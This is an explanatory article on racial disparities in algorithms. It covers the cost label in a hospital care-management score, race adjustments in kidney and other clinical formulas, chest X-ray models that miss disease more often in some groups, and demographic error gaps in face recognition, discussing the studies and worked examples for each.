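- **Different illnesses** explain part of it. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the gap falls from $1,801 to $1,144, so about a third of it reflects which conditions people had.
- **Income, travel and working hours** remain possible explanations, because the cost comparisons hold only illness constant.
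- **Trust and treatment by doctors** also remain possible, and the cost comparisons cannot separate them from poverty.

Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. This pattern would be expected if they were getting care late, and it makes it less likely that they simply needed less care. But both poverty and distrust could delay care, so the pattern doesn't distinguish between them.

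A trial by Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2018), which Obermeyer and colleagues cite, randomly assigned Black patients in Oakland, California, to a Black or a white doctor. Those with a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care. Because the assignment was random, income is unlikely to explain the difference, which is evidence that doctors matter. But the trial studied preventive care rather than total spending, so it can't show how much of the $1,144 comes from patients' encounters with doctors.

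### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, with the same method but different labels, and again left out race. They tested the models on patients who were not in the training data. The table describes the patients above the 97th percentile of each model's predictions.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
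|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The new group accounted for less of the hospital's spending but more of its patients' illness.

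Predicting cost has a rationale, since care management is partly meant to save money and claims data record spending precisely. The Society of Actuaries also measured accuracy at predicting cost when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, care-management programmes work mainly by preventing crises, and they increase spending on primary care and home care. Even a health system that cared only about savings would therefore have reason to predict avoidable costs, those from emergency visits and hospital stays. Switching to that label raised the Black share from 14.1 to 21.0 percent.

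The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it can enter the count, so people who see doctors less often may look healthier than they are. If this is more common among Black patients, the count also understates their illness. Every label in the table also relies on the assumption that the people with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme, which the study did not test.

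The developer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

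Doctors' judgment had not corrected the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent, and the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9 percent.

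### Cost labels since 2019

Most care management tools are proprietary, so it is hard to know how many have changed their labels. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the problem only because they had the score, its inputs and the patients' medical records. In 2019 they hoped a future version of the product would include a better label.

Cost is still the standard label in Medicare risk adjustment. Medicare Advantage, the private-plan version of Medicare, pays insurers more for members who are expected to cost more. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) explains that the payment formula predicts spending from demographic characteristics and diagnoses. Predicting cost makes more sense here, because the payments are meant to cover insurers' expenses. But if a group has been getting too little care, the formula treats that group's low spending as normal.

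More accurate cost prediction could make this worse. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026) tested a model, Franklin, that predicted costs much more accurately than the current formula for both Black and white beneficiaries. Franklin put 15.8 percent of Black beneficiaries in the tenth of people with the lowest predicted costs, compared with 10.1 percent under the current formula. By actual costs, 16.0 percent were in the lowest tenth. Insurers would probably be paid less for many of these people, whether their costs were low because they were healthy or because they were going without care.

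### Formulas that include race

The cost score did not use race as an input, but many clinical formulas have. The best-known example is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, which measures how well the kidneys filter blood. Doctors calculate it from the level of creatinine, a waste product. In 1999 researchers modified the equation to adjust Black patients' results, which made a Black patient's kidneys appear healthier than those of a white patient with the same blood test result. According to the Arizona Daily Star, the researchers relied on studies with few Black participants and a false theory about racial differences in creatinine.

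This mattered because American patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. If the adjustment raised the result by a fifth, a patient with an unadjusted eGFR of 18 would have an official result of 21.6, and couldn't start accumulating time until the unadjusted figure fell below 17.

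The national transplant network has required race-neutral calculations for new registrations since July 27, 2022, according to UNOS, which administers the waiting list. In 2023 the network also told hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients already on the list had lost. According to the American Kidney Fund, a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that this policy was associated with about five more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black patients. The policy changed the waiting times of more than 21,000 people, and 7,484 of those who gained time received a kidney during the study. Many of them would have received one anyway, so the increase of five per 1,000 better reflects the policy's effect.

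Fewer than a third of Black candidates regained any waiting time, partly because records were missing. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital, of whom 109 regained an average of 2.7 years. Another 104 regained none because the hospital lacked the necessary laboratory results. People who had little medical care before their kidneys failed are probably less likely to have these results, so the remedy may miss some of the people already harmed by unequal access to care.

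Other specialties have also dropped race from their formulas. An American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 that doctors should not use race to interpret lung function tests, according to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*. However, Durham (2025) reports that 42 risk calculators, 15 medications, five medical devices and five laboratory results still used race or ethnicity as of March 2025.

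Removing race from a risk score can also harm Black patients. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) examined a score that relied partly on family history of disease, which was less completely recorded for Black participants. Without a race adjustment, the score underestimated their risk. Black participants made up 66.1 percent of the higher-risk half under the race-blind version and 74.4 percent under the adjusted one. Doctors who used the race-blind version to decide whom to screen would screen fewer of the Black patients who needed it.

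## Chest X-ray models that miss disease more often in Black patients

Models that read chest X-rays make different errors on Black and white patients, even though an X-ray contains neither the medical bills that brought race into the cost score nor the explicit race term in the kidney equation. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that such models wrongly labeled Black patients healthy more often than white patients. Later work reproduced the gap, but researchers still disagree about its cause.

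### How "no finding" measures missed disease

The researchers trained the same kind of neural network on three public collections:

- MIMIC-CXR, with 371,858 images from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston
- CheXpert, with 223,648 images from Stanford Hospital
- ChestX-ray14, with 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland

They also trained it on all three combined. Only the Boston data included race and insurance, so the study's results on race come from one hospital.

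The labels for the Boston and Stanford images came from software that searched radiologists' written reports for mentions of disease. If the software marked no disease as present, the image was labeled "no finding". When a model predicted "no finding" for an image that did have a disease label, the researchers counted that as a missed disease. Papers in this field call this error rate the false positive rate, because "no finding" is the positive answer. A clearer name is the miss rate, the share of X-rays with a recorded disease for which the model predicts "no finding".

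Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues focused on missed disease because hospitals may use chest X-ray models for triage. A patient given the wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor, who can correct it, but a sick patient wrongly labeled healthy may wait longer for care.

In the Boston data, miss rates were higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women had a higher miss rate than white women, and the highest rates were among under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the published results for four groups defined by race and sex together. The highest and lowest miss rates were 12.2 percentage points apart, compared with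 about 3.6 points expected from chance alone, after an adjustment for patients with several images.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) has the clearest figures for race alone. In that study, a similar network trained on the Boston data missed disease in 25 percent of X-rays of Black patients with a recorded disease and 19 percent of those of white patients.

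The pattern was different in the NIH collection, where miss rates were higher for men and for people over 80. But its test set had only 37 "no finding" images of people over 80, and the NIH Clinical Center admits patients because they have an illness its researchers are studying.

The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. In Glocker and colleagues' Boston results, the model wrongly reported disease in 20 percent of X-rays of healthy Black patients and 25 percent of those of healthy white patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this pattern as evidence that the models selectively underdiagnose some groups, since a model that was worse at reading those groups' images would make more errors of both kinds. The pattern does count against worse image reading as the explanation, but it would appear whenever one group's disease scores are lower overall and everyone has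 the same cutoff, whatever made the scores lower.

### Models can read race from an X-ray

One possible reason for lower scores is that the models recognise a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random member of a racial group than to a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

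The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation:

| Possible explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| Body size | Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55. Among patients of similar body mass index, the image models still reached 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Disease | Disease labels alone reached at most 0.61. In images with no finding, the AUC for Black patients was still 0.95 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | At most 0.65 |
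| Bone density | 0.96 for Black patients in the Boston data after the researchers removed the bone density information |
| Image quality | 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones |
| Equipment and hospital | Models trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital could still predict race |

In most cases a model could predict race almost as well from a ninth of the image as from all of it. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any feature that explained the result. Later work suggests that some of the signal is very simple. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), Burns and colleagues predicted race from a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, without using the pixels' positions.

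The result does not extend equally to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less well. The models also transferred poorly between hospitals and seemed to rely on known differences between the groups of patients.

### How one cutoff can produce two miss rates

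A model that can recognise race does not necessarily use it to detect disease. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that differences in patients, disease prevalence and label accuracy could all produce unequal miss rates. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised a similar objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

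Disease severity is the simplest case. In an invented example, a model misses 10 percent of obvious disease and 40 percent of subtle disease, regardless of the patient's race.

| | Obvious disease | Subtle disease | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sick white patients | 70, of whom the model misses 7 | 30, of whom the model misses 12 | 19 |
| 100 sick Black patients | 50, of whom the model misses 5 | 50, of whom the model misses 20 | 25 |

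The example reproduces the Boston miss rates with a model that treats equally visible disease the same way in Black and white patients. The real data contain a difference of this sort. Among the Boston X-rays with any finding, Glocker and colleagues counted pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in about 38 percent of those from white patients but only 26 percent of those from Black patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that effusion was less common among the patients their model missed than among sick patients in general, which suggests that it is relatively easy to detect.

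If a model gave the same score to the same shadow in everyone, a lower prevalence (base rate) of disease in one group would not change that group's miss rate. But models can also estimate a patient's age from an X-ray, and disease is less common in younger people, so a model could give the same shadow a lower score in a younger patient.

Suppose a faint shadow is twice as common in sick people as in healthy people, and the model reports disease when its probability is above 50 percent. If half of older patients are sick, the odds of disease given the shadow are 1 × 2 = 2, or a probability of 67 percent, so the model reports disease. If 30 percent of younger patients are sick, the odds are (0.3/0.7) × 2 = 0.86, or a probability of 46 percent, so the model classifies them as healthy. Both probabilities are correct, but the model misses every sick younger patient with this shadow.

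Black patients in the Boston data were on average five years younger than white patients, and 38 percent of their X-rays had no finding, compared with 29 percent for white patients. Age doesn't fully explain the difference in these rates. Among women under 40 in the Stanford data, Bernhardt and colleagues report "no finding" rates of 21 percent for Black women and 15 percent for white women. A model that recognised race could therefore use it, as it uses age, to estimate the probability of disease. It would then miss more disease in Black patients even though its probabilities were well calibrated. The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

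### Errors in the labels

Bernhardt and colleagues also object to the labels used to test the models. Suppose 100 Black patients are sick, but radiologists overlook disease in 20 of them, and the software labels those 20 "no finding". A model that learns to repeat the radiologists' mistakes will match every label and appear to miss nobody, while one that correctly detects all 100 cases will appear to raise 20 false alarms. The researchers had split each collection at random into training and test images, so both parts contained the same kinds of mistakes.

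In this example, underdiagnosis by doctors hides missed disease, but it cannot by itself make an accurate model appear to miss more disease in Black patients, as models did in the studies. Labelling healthy patients as sick can have that effect. Suppose the labelling software wrongly records a disease for one in ten healthy patients of either race. If 30 of every 100 white patients are healthy, it labels 73 as sick, 3 of them wrongly. If 40 of every 100 Black patients are healthy, it labels 64 as sick, 4 of them wrongly. A perfect model would declare the wrongly labelled patients healthy, and these correct answers would be counted as misses. Its measured miss rates would be 4 percent for white patients and 6 percent for Black patients.

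Bernhardt and colleagues cite a comparison in which "no finding" labels had an F1 score of 0.76 against radiologists' own annotations. F1 combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of true cases they capture, and a perfect score is 1. Errors in these labels could account for part of a six-point gap, but nobody can calculate how much without knowing the errors for each race.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) presents evidence that label noise is not a major cause, since radiologists did not disagree with one another disproportionately often about any one group. Comparing radiologists' readings can reveal random errors, but not a mistake that most of them share. There are also signs of unequal care at the Boston hospital. TechTarget reports a study of emergency patients there and in Michigan, in which white patients received tests at a rate 4.5 percent higher than Black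 patients of the same sex and age with similar complaints and triage scores. When patients aren't tested, their illnesses can be missing from the records used to train medical models, although the study doesn't show that radiologists misread Black patients' X-rays.

### The original authors' answer

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already acknowledged in their original paper that disease was not equally common in every group, but they argued that equal miss rates were still desirable. If a hospital's model misses a larger share of sick Black patients because disease is rarer among them, those patients still go without treatment. They also warned that nobody had checked how accurately the labelling software worked for different groups.

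They think the labels probably already reflected doctors' underdiagnosis of Black patients, and that the models amplified it by also missing patients whom doctors had diagnosed correctly. Unlike their argument about harm, the claim of amplification depends on the cause of the gap, and it is hard to test without labels more reliable than the original reports.

The answer also affects the remedy. If one group's scores are merely lower overall, a hospital could set a separate cutoff for that group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues objected that small groups provide too little data to set a cutoff accurately, that the number of cutoffs multiplies as groups overlap, and that self-reported race has no clear boundaries. Equalising the miss rates could also make the false alarm rates more unequal. If the labels are wrong, a new cutoff will not correct them, and Bernhardt and colleagues think relabelling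 the images would be the most effective remedy.

### Comparing similar patients

To test how much the mix of patients affected miss rates, Glocker and colleagues drew new test sets from the existing images, balanced by race and with a similar age distribution and disease prevalence in each racial group. They did not retrain the models. The table shows the results.

| | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
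|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any disease, Boston | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Any disease, Stanford | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Pleural effusion, Boston | 16% | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| Pleural effusion, Stanford | 23% | 29% | 22% | 28% |

For disease in general, the gap nearly disappeared after resampling, which is strong evidence that the mix of patients produced most of it. A model trained at Stanford also had the same miss rates on the Boston images as the model trained in Boston, 25 and 19 percent, which is consistent with this explanation. However, resampling changes the test set but not the mix of patients at the hospital, and Black patients in the original Boston data still had a higher miss rate.

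For pleural effusion, the gap did not shrink. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reports that racial disparities tend to disappear after controls of this kind, which is true of the "no finding" results but not of effusion. At Stanford, the model was also slightly worse at ranking Black patients with effusion above Black patients without it, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.87 for white patients, so a new cutoff could not have removed the whole difference. Lotfinia and colleagues reanalyzed the original test sets, which also included Asian patients, and found that the racial difference in detecting effusion was larger than chance would explain at Stanford, but not clearly so in Boston.

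Matching on age and prevalence leaves other differences in place. For example, the effusions in Black patients may have been smaller. Hospitals also take X-rays from different angles, and often use a portable machine at the bedside for people too ill to stand. Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that such technical factors affect how well models recognise race. Lotter then set a separate cutoff for each angle instead of each race. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, this reduced the largest gap between racial groups in disease detection from 7.7 to 4.2 percentage points for a model trained in Boston, and from 7.5 to 5.4 for one trained at Stanford. The angle therefore accounts for part of the gap, and a hospital can correct that part without recording anyone's race.

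### Do models use the race they can read?

Gichoya and colleagues found that networks trained only to detect disease also contained information about race. To test for this, researchers usually keep the trained network fixed and replace its final layer, which makes the diagnosis, with a new layer trained to predict race. Glocker and colleagues later ran this test on networks trained in very different ways. The AUC measures how well the new layer identifies Black patients in the Stanford data.

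| What the network had learned from | AUC |
|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 |
| X-rays of white patients only | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random settings) | 0.67 |

A network trained only on everyday photographs scored as well on the test as the disease model, though it can't have learned to use race in diagnosis. The test therefore shows that the image contains information about race, but not that the disease model uses it. When Glocker and colleagues trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together, it represented race and disease largely separately. They found no strong evidence that the models used race, though the scores for effusion were still shifted for Black patients.

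In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead concluded that their models used demographic information as a shortcut, meaning a pattern that helps prediction in the training data but has no clinical basis. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston data, varying the disease, settings and correction method. Models that contained more information about race tended to have larger racial gaps in missed effusion, with a correlation of 0.71. For "no finding", the correlation was 0.81 when they compared white men with Black women.

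The correlation alone does not show that retaining information about race widens the gap, because the settings that make a model retain more of it could also widen the gap in another way. The correction methods provide better evidence. Some penalise a network if another model can identify a patient's group from its internal data, and others give more weight to groups with few examples or large errors. Within the Boston data, several methods reduced gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy. Removing group information and seeing the gap shrink is closer to an experiment, although a method that directly targets the worst-served group can shrink the gap whatever caused it. However, models with more equal miss rates for "no finding" had less equal calibration.

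### Corrections that fail at new hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on images from other hospitals. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not consistently fairer elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of disease and demographic trait, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another three, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere.

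The preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) gives the example of a model trained at Stanford that had almost equal miss rates for men and women there. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, creating a gap of 3.2 points. A developer could not have discovered from the Stanford data that the change in hospital would affect women more than men.

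Models that contained less information about demographic traits were often the fairest at new hospitals. Developers can use this pattern to choose between models before they have data from a new hospital, but the hospital would still need to check the error rates on its own patients.

### Foundation models

Developers increasingly start from a foundation model, a large network that learns general features from many images and can be used for many purposes. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in 2025, tested models that learn from both images and text. In the Boston data, miss rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. The paper's 2024 preprint also reports significantly higher miss rates for some groups defined by more than one trait, such as Black women.

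Lotfinia and colleagues ran a broader test in 2026. They built 117 models by training a detector for each of 13 findings on each of nine public image networks, including foundation models. Each model used the same cutoff for all patients. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, no model had a statistically significant racial difference in how well it ranked sick patients above healthy ones or in the share of disease it detected.

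The false alarm rates did differ significantly in 107 models in Boston, where the group with the highest rate had a median of 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays than the group with the lowest. White patients most often had the highest rate there. At Stanford, the rates differed significantly in 54 models, with a median difference of 6. Black patients at Stanford had the lowest false alarm rate in 68 models and the lowest detection rate in 69. Random ordering would have given them the lowest detection rate in about 39. This again suggests that a single cutoff is stricter for some groups than for others.

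The lack of significant differences in detection does not contradict the earlier studies. Lotfinia and colleagues tested individual findings instead of "no finding", and their method was more cautious because it treated images of the same patient as related. Their method could also miss real differences. In the Boston data, a gap in AUC typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, and the median gap was 0.06.

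The researchers also trained 22 networks, some on equal numbers of images from each racial category, and then trained the final disease classifiers on the original, unbalanced data in every case. The typical difference in false alarms within a hospital was 9.6 percentage points when the networks were trained on balanced data, 8.9 with the original mix, and 9.3 with an untrained network. Unequal numbers in the early stage of training are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the difference, but the experiment does not rule out unequal numbers in the later stage.

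### Evidence that could identify the cause

The gap in missed effusion is the hardest to explain because it remained after matching on age and prevalence. Subtler disease, differences in how technicians took the images, label errors and the models' use of race as a shortcut could each contribute, but the public datasets lack the information to separate their effects.

A CT scan or ultrasound from the same day could confirm whether a patient had an effusion and how large it was. Researchers could then compare Black and white patients with equally large effusions, X-rayed from the same angle on the same type of machine. If the gap closed, differences in severity or in how the images were taken would explain it. If it closed only when the scans replaced the labels from radiology reports, errors in those labels would explain it. If it remained with accurate labels and similar images, researchers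 would have stronger grounds to suspect that the model was responding to race or something closely tied to it. They would need enough Black patients at several hospitals to distinguish a five-point gap from chance, and the Stanford test set had only 879.

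## Face recognition, false matches and wrongful arrests

Like chest X-ray models, face recognition software usually applies one cutoff to everyone and has error rates that differ between racial groups. Whether a match is correct is less open to dispute than a diagnosis in radiology, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Public debate has often confused three tasks. Classification software estimates a trait, such as gender, from a single photograph. Verification software tests whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face. Identification software searches a database for the person in a new photograph, as police do with an image from a security camera.

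The best-known study of racial bias in face software, *Gender Shades* by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), tested gender classification. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by skin type instead of race, and ran them through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Error rates were at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women. According to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), most media coverage didn't distinguish this task from face recognition, though the classifiers didn't identify anyone. Microsoft soon made its classifier far more accurate on Black women by balancing its training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

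### Vectors and thresholds

Verification and identification both start with a neural network that turns each face into a vector, a list of numbers. Developers train the network on photographs labelled with people's identities. Training makes the vectors of two photographs more similar if they show the same person and less similar if they show different people. The network can then produce vectors for people who were not in the training photographs.

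In the system that Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) used in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, each vector has 512 numbers. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. Vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. The software declares a match if the similarity reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, in which the software mistakes one person for another, but increases missed matches, in which it fails to match two images of the same person.

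In an invented example, the vectors of one group's faces lie slightly closer together than another group's. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the threshold is 0.40 for everyone.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of two strangers | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| False matches | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 4,300 |
| Average score of two photographs of one person | 0.70 | 0.75 |
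| Missed matches | 1 in 741 | 1 in 4,300 |

A shift of 0.05 gives group B about seven times as many false matches, and a shift of 0.10 would give it 43 times as many. Small shifts have large effects because false matches come from the extreme end of the curve. But group B also has fewer missed matches.

Raising the threshold to 0.45 would cut false matches to 1 in 294,000 for group A and 1 in 31,600 for group B, but group B's rate would go from seven times group A's to nine times. A separate threshold for each group could equalise the rates, but the software usually can't adjust its threshold to whoever is in the photograph, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

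### The government's tests

NIST published the first large study of differences in face recognition error rates between demographic groups, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). The study tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, drawn from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

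In the mugshots, African Americans had elevated false match rates but the lowest missed match rates. Higher similarity scores for all pairs of Black faces would produce this combination, as in the example. Grother and colleagues cautioned that something else might explain the low missed match rate, such as less time between a person's photographs. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher missed match rates than others.

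The results also varied greatly between algorithms. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that false matches were more common for African American women in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots. But several developers' search algorithms had no detectable difference in false matches between groups, and one of these, from NEC, was the most accurate on many measures.

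The face recognition industry emphasises that the false match rates themselves are low. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* notes that only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1 percent for any group in the mugshots, and gives an example of 0.025 percent for Black men. That rate is low for unlocking a phone, but at the same threshold, a search comparing one Black man's photograph with 100,000 mugshots of other Black men would produce about 25 false matches.

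Face recognition software has become much more accurate since 2019, but large ratios between groups' error rates remain. The table combines verification results up to March 2025, which the Federation of American Scientists analysed, with search results that NIST updated in December 2025.

| Test | Groups compared | Ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, average of the ten best algorithms | West Africans and Eastern Europeans | 23 |
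| Verification, best algorithm | West Africans and Eastern Europeans | 17 |
| Verification, best algorithm | West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 | 358 |
| Search, one algorithm | West African and Eastern European women | 19 |
| Search, another algorithm | Any group and Eastern European women | At most 3 |

These tests use country of birth as a stand-in for race, so they don't give a separate figure for African Americans. Photographs from different countries can also differ in lighting, cameras and label accuracy. The chief scientist of a leading vendor told the Federation's researchers that in practice his company finds a ratio of about 1.5 between racial groups.

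Baker (2022), in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition*, argued that recent improvements showed that the disparities were largely the result of a couple of technical issues. Later figures support this claim only in part. Some companies reduced their ratios within two or three years, which suggests that large gaps are not inevitable. At others, the ratio stayed the same or grew even as total errors fell.

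### Who is in the database

The make-up of a database can produce unequal false matches even if the software treats all faces alike. If f is the chance that two strangers from the same group match, and the database contains n people from that group, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

This assumes that the software compares the photograph with each entry separately, which some search algorithms don't do, and it ignores matches between groups. With f at one in a million, a person has a 2 percent chance of a false match if their group has 20,000 entries and a 9.5 percent chance if it has 100,000. If police arrest Black people at a higher rate, searches of a mugshot database will compare innocent Black people with more entries from their own group.

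The 19-fold gap in NIST's search test would probably have been larger if the database had contained equal numbers of West African and Eastern European women. It contained 10,675 West African women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so the West African women had fewer chances of a false match.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people of color, but the test could not show whether this was due to the software or to the makeup of the mugshot database. Amazon objected that the mugshots might have over-represented people of color, and that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 percent instead of the 99 percent Amazon recommended for police. The ACLU replied that a default setting with so many errors was itself dangerous.

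### Would balanced training data close the gap?

Too few training photographs of a group could explain why its vectors lie close together. In an extreme case, a network trained on photographs of only one Black person might learn to treat dark skin as a sign of that person's identity, and never learn the features that distinguish Black people from one another. There is evidence that training data matters. Most algorithms that Grother and colleagues tested had high false match rates for East Asians, but several from Chinese developers had low ones, sometimes lower than for white people, probably because they were trained on more East Asian faces.

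However, balancing the training data has not reliably closed the accuracy gap between races. The Federation of American Scientists describes experiments in which balanced data still produced unequal accuracy, and others in which less balanced data produced smaller gaps. Photographs can differ between groups even when each group has the same number. In the BUPT-Balancedface dataset, which has equal numbers of images of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, the Asian and Indian faces consistently appear larger in the frame. Pangelinan and colleagues write that demographic balance doesn't seem to be an effective remedy, but the study they cite balanced men and women, so it is weak evidence about race. Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check how much of the gap in NIST's tests comes from imbalance.

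### Lighting, hair and skin tone

Poor lighting mainly causes missed matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that underexposing dark-skinned people or overexposing fair-skinned people makes it harder to match two photographs of the same person. False matches, however, occur even in pristine photographs.

Pangelinan and colleagues studied lighting in mugshots of 5,929 Black and 2,798 white women. They scored the similarity between photographs of the same woman and measured the gap between the two groups' scores relative to the spread of the scores. They then repeated the measurement on pairs of photographs with better or more similar lighting.

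| Pairs selected | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|
| Both photographs had almost the same brightness | 46.8% |
| Neither photograph had its skin pixels concentrated around a single brightness | 57.6% |
| Black and white women's photographs had similar patterns of brightness | 30.6% |

Black women had higher same-person scores than white women from the start, so this result does not show that better lighting halves racial bias against Black women. Better lighting narrowed the gap by improving white women's scores more, probably because many of their original photographs were overexposed. The experiment did not measure false matches. The researchers also selected existing photographs rather than relighting them, so the selected pairs could have differed in other ways.

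In earlier work, the same team found that two strangers were more likely to match if both photographs were underexposed or both were overexposed. Lighting may therefore add to false matches, but it can't explain the large gaps NIST found using high-quality photographs.

Hairstyles can also affect error rates by covering part of the face or changing between photographs. But much of the research on hair concerns the gap in error rates between men and women, so there is little evidence that hairstyles explain the racial gap.

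Skin tone affects how a camera records a face, though faces also differ between racial groups in other ways. In *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) applied the image-quality measures in an international standard to people grouped by skin tone on a ten-step scale. Darker skin scored clearly lower only on average brightness and dynamic range, the spread between light and dark. Overall quality scores did not differ noticeably. A passport office that rejected photographs for low brightness could therefore turn away more dark-skinned applicants even when their photographs were just as useful for recognition.

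Dark skin also can't explain the general pattern of false matches. In the 2019 study, East Asians had some of the highest rates, and South Asians, who on average have darker skin, had slightly lower ones. Grother and colleagues did not analyse errors by skin tone, so its effect within any one racial group remains unclear.

### Blurred and distorted images

NIST's tests use portraits or border photographs, but police often have only a blurred frame from a security camera. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) used artificial faces to test how poor image quality affects face recognition. They generated 50,000 faces with one program and used another to label their race and gender. In each of 256 rounds, they searched a database of 167 faces for matches to 167 other images, of which 83 had a true match and 84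 did not. They varied the contrast, brightness, blur, resolution and angle of the search images one at a time.

False matches were most common when images were close to their original quality. Missed matches increased as quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. The highest missed match rate was about 20 times the highest false match rate. Black people, particularly Black women, tended to have more false matches, while white men often had the fewest. Asian and Black women generally had the most missed matches. As image quality fell, group differences shrank for false matches but grew for missed matches.

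Cuellar and colleagues write in their discussion that false matches also increase as image quality declines. This contradicts their main result, although low contrast and high brightness did produce many false matches. The experiment's database was tiny compared with police databases. About 5 percent of the generated faces were Black, so the software that created them may have produced an unrealistically narrow range of Black faces.

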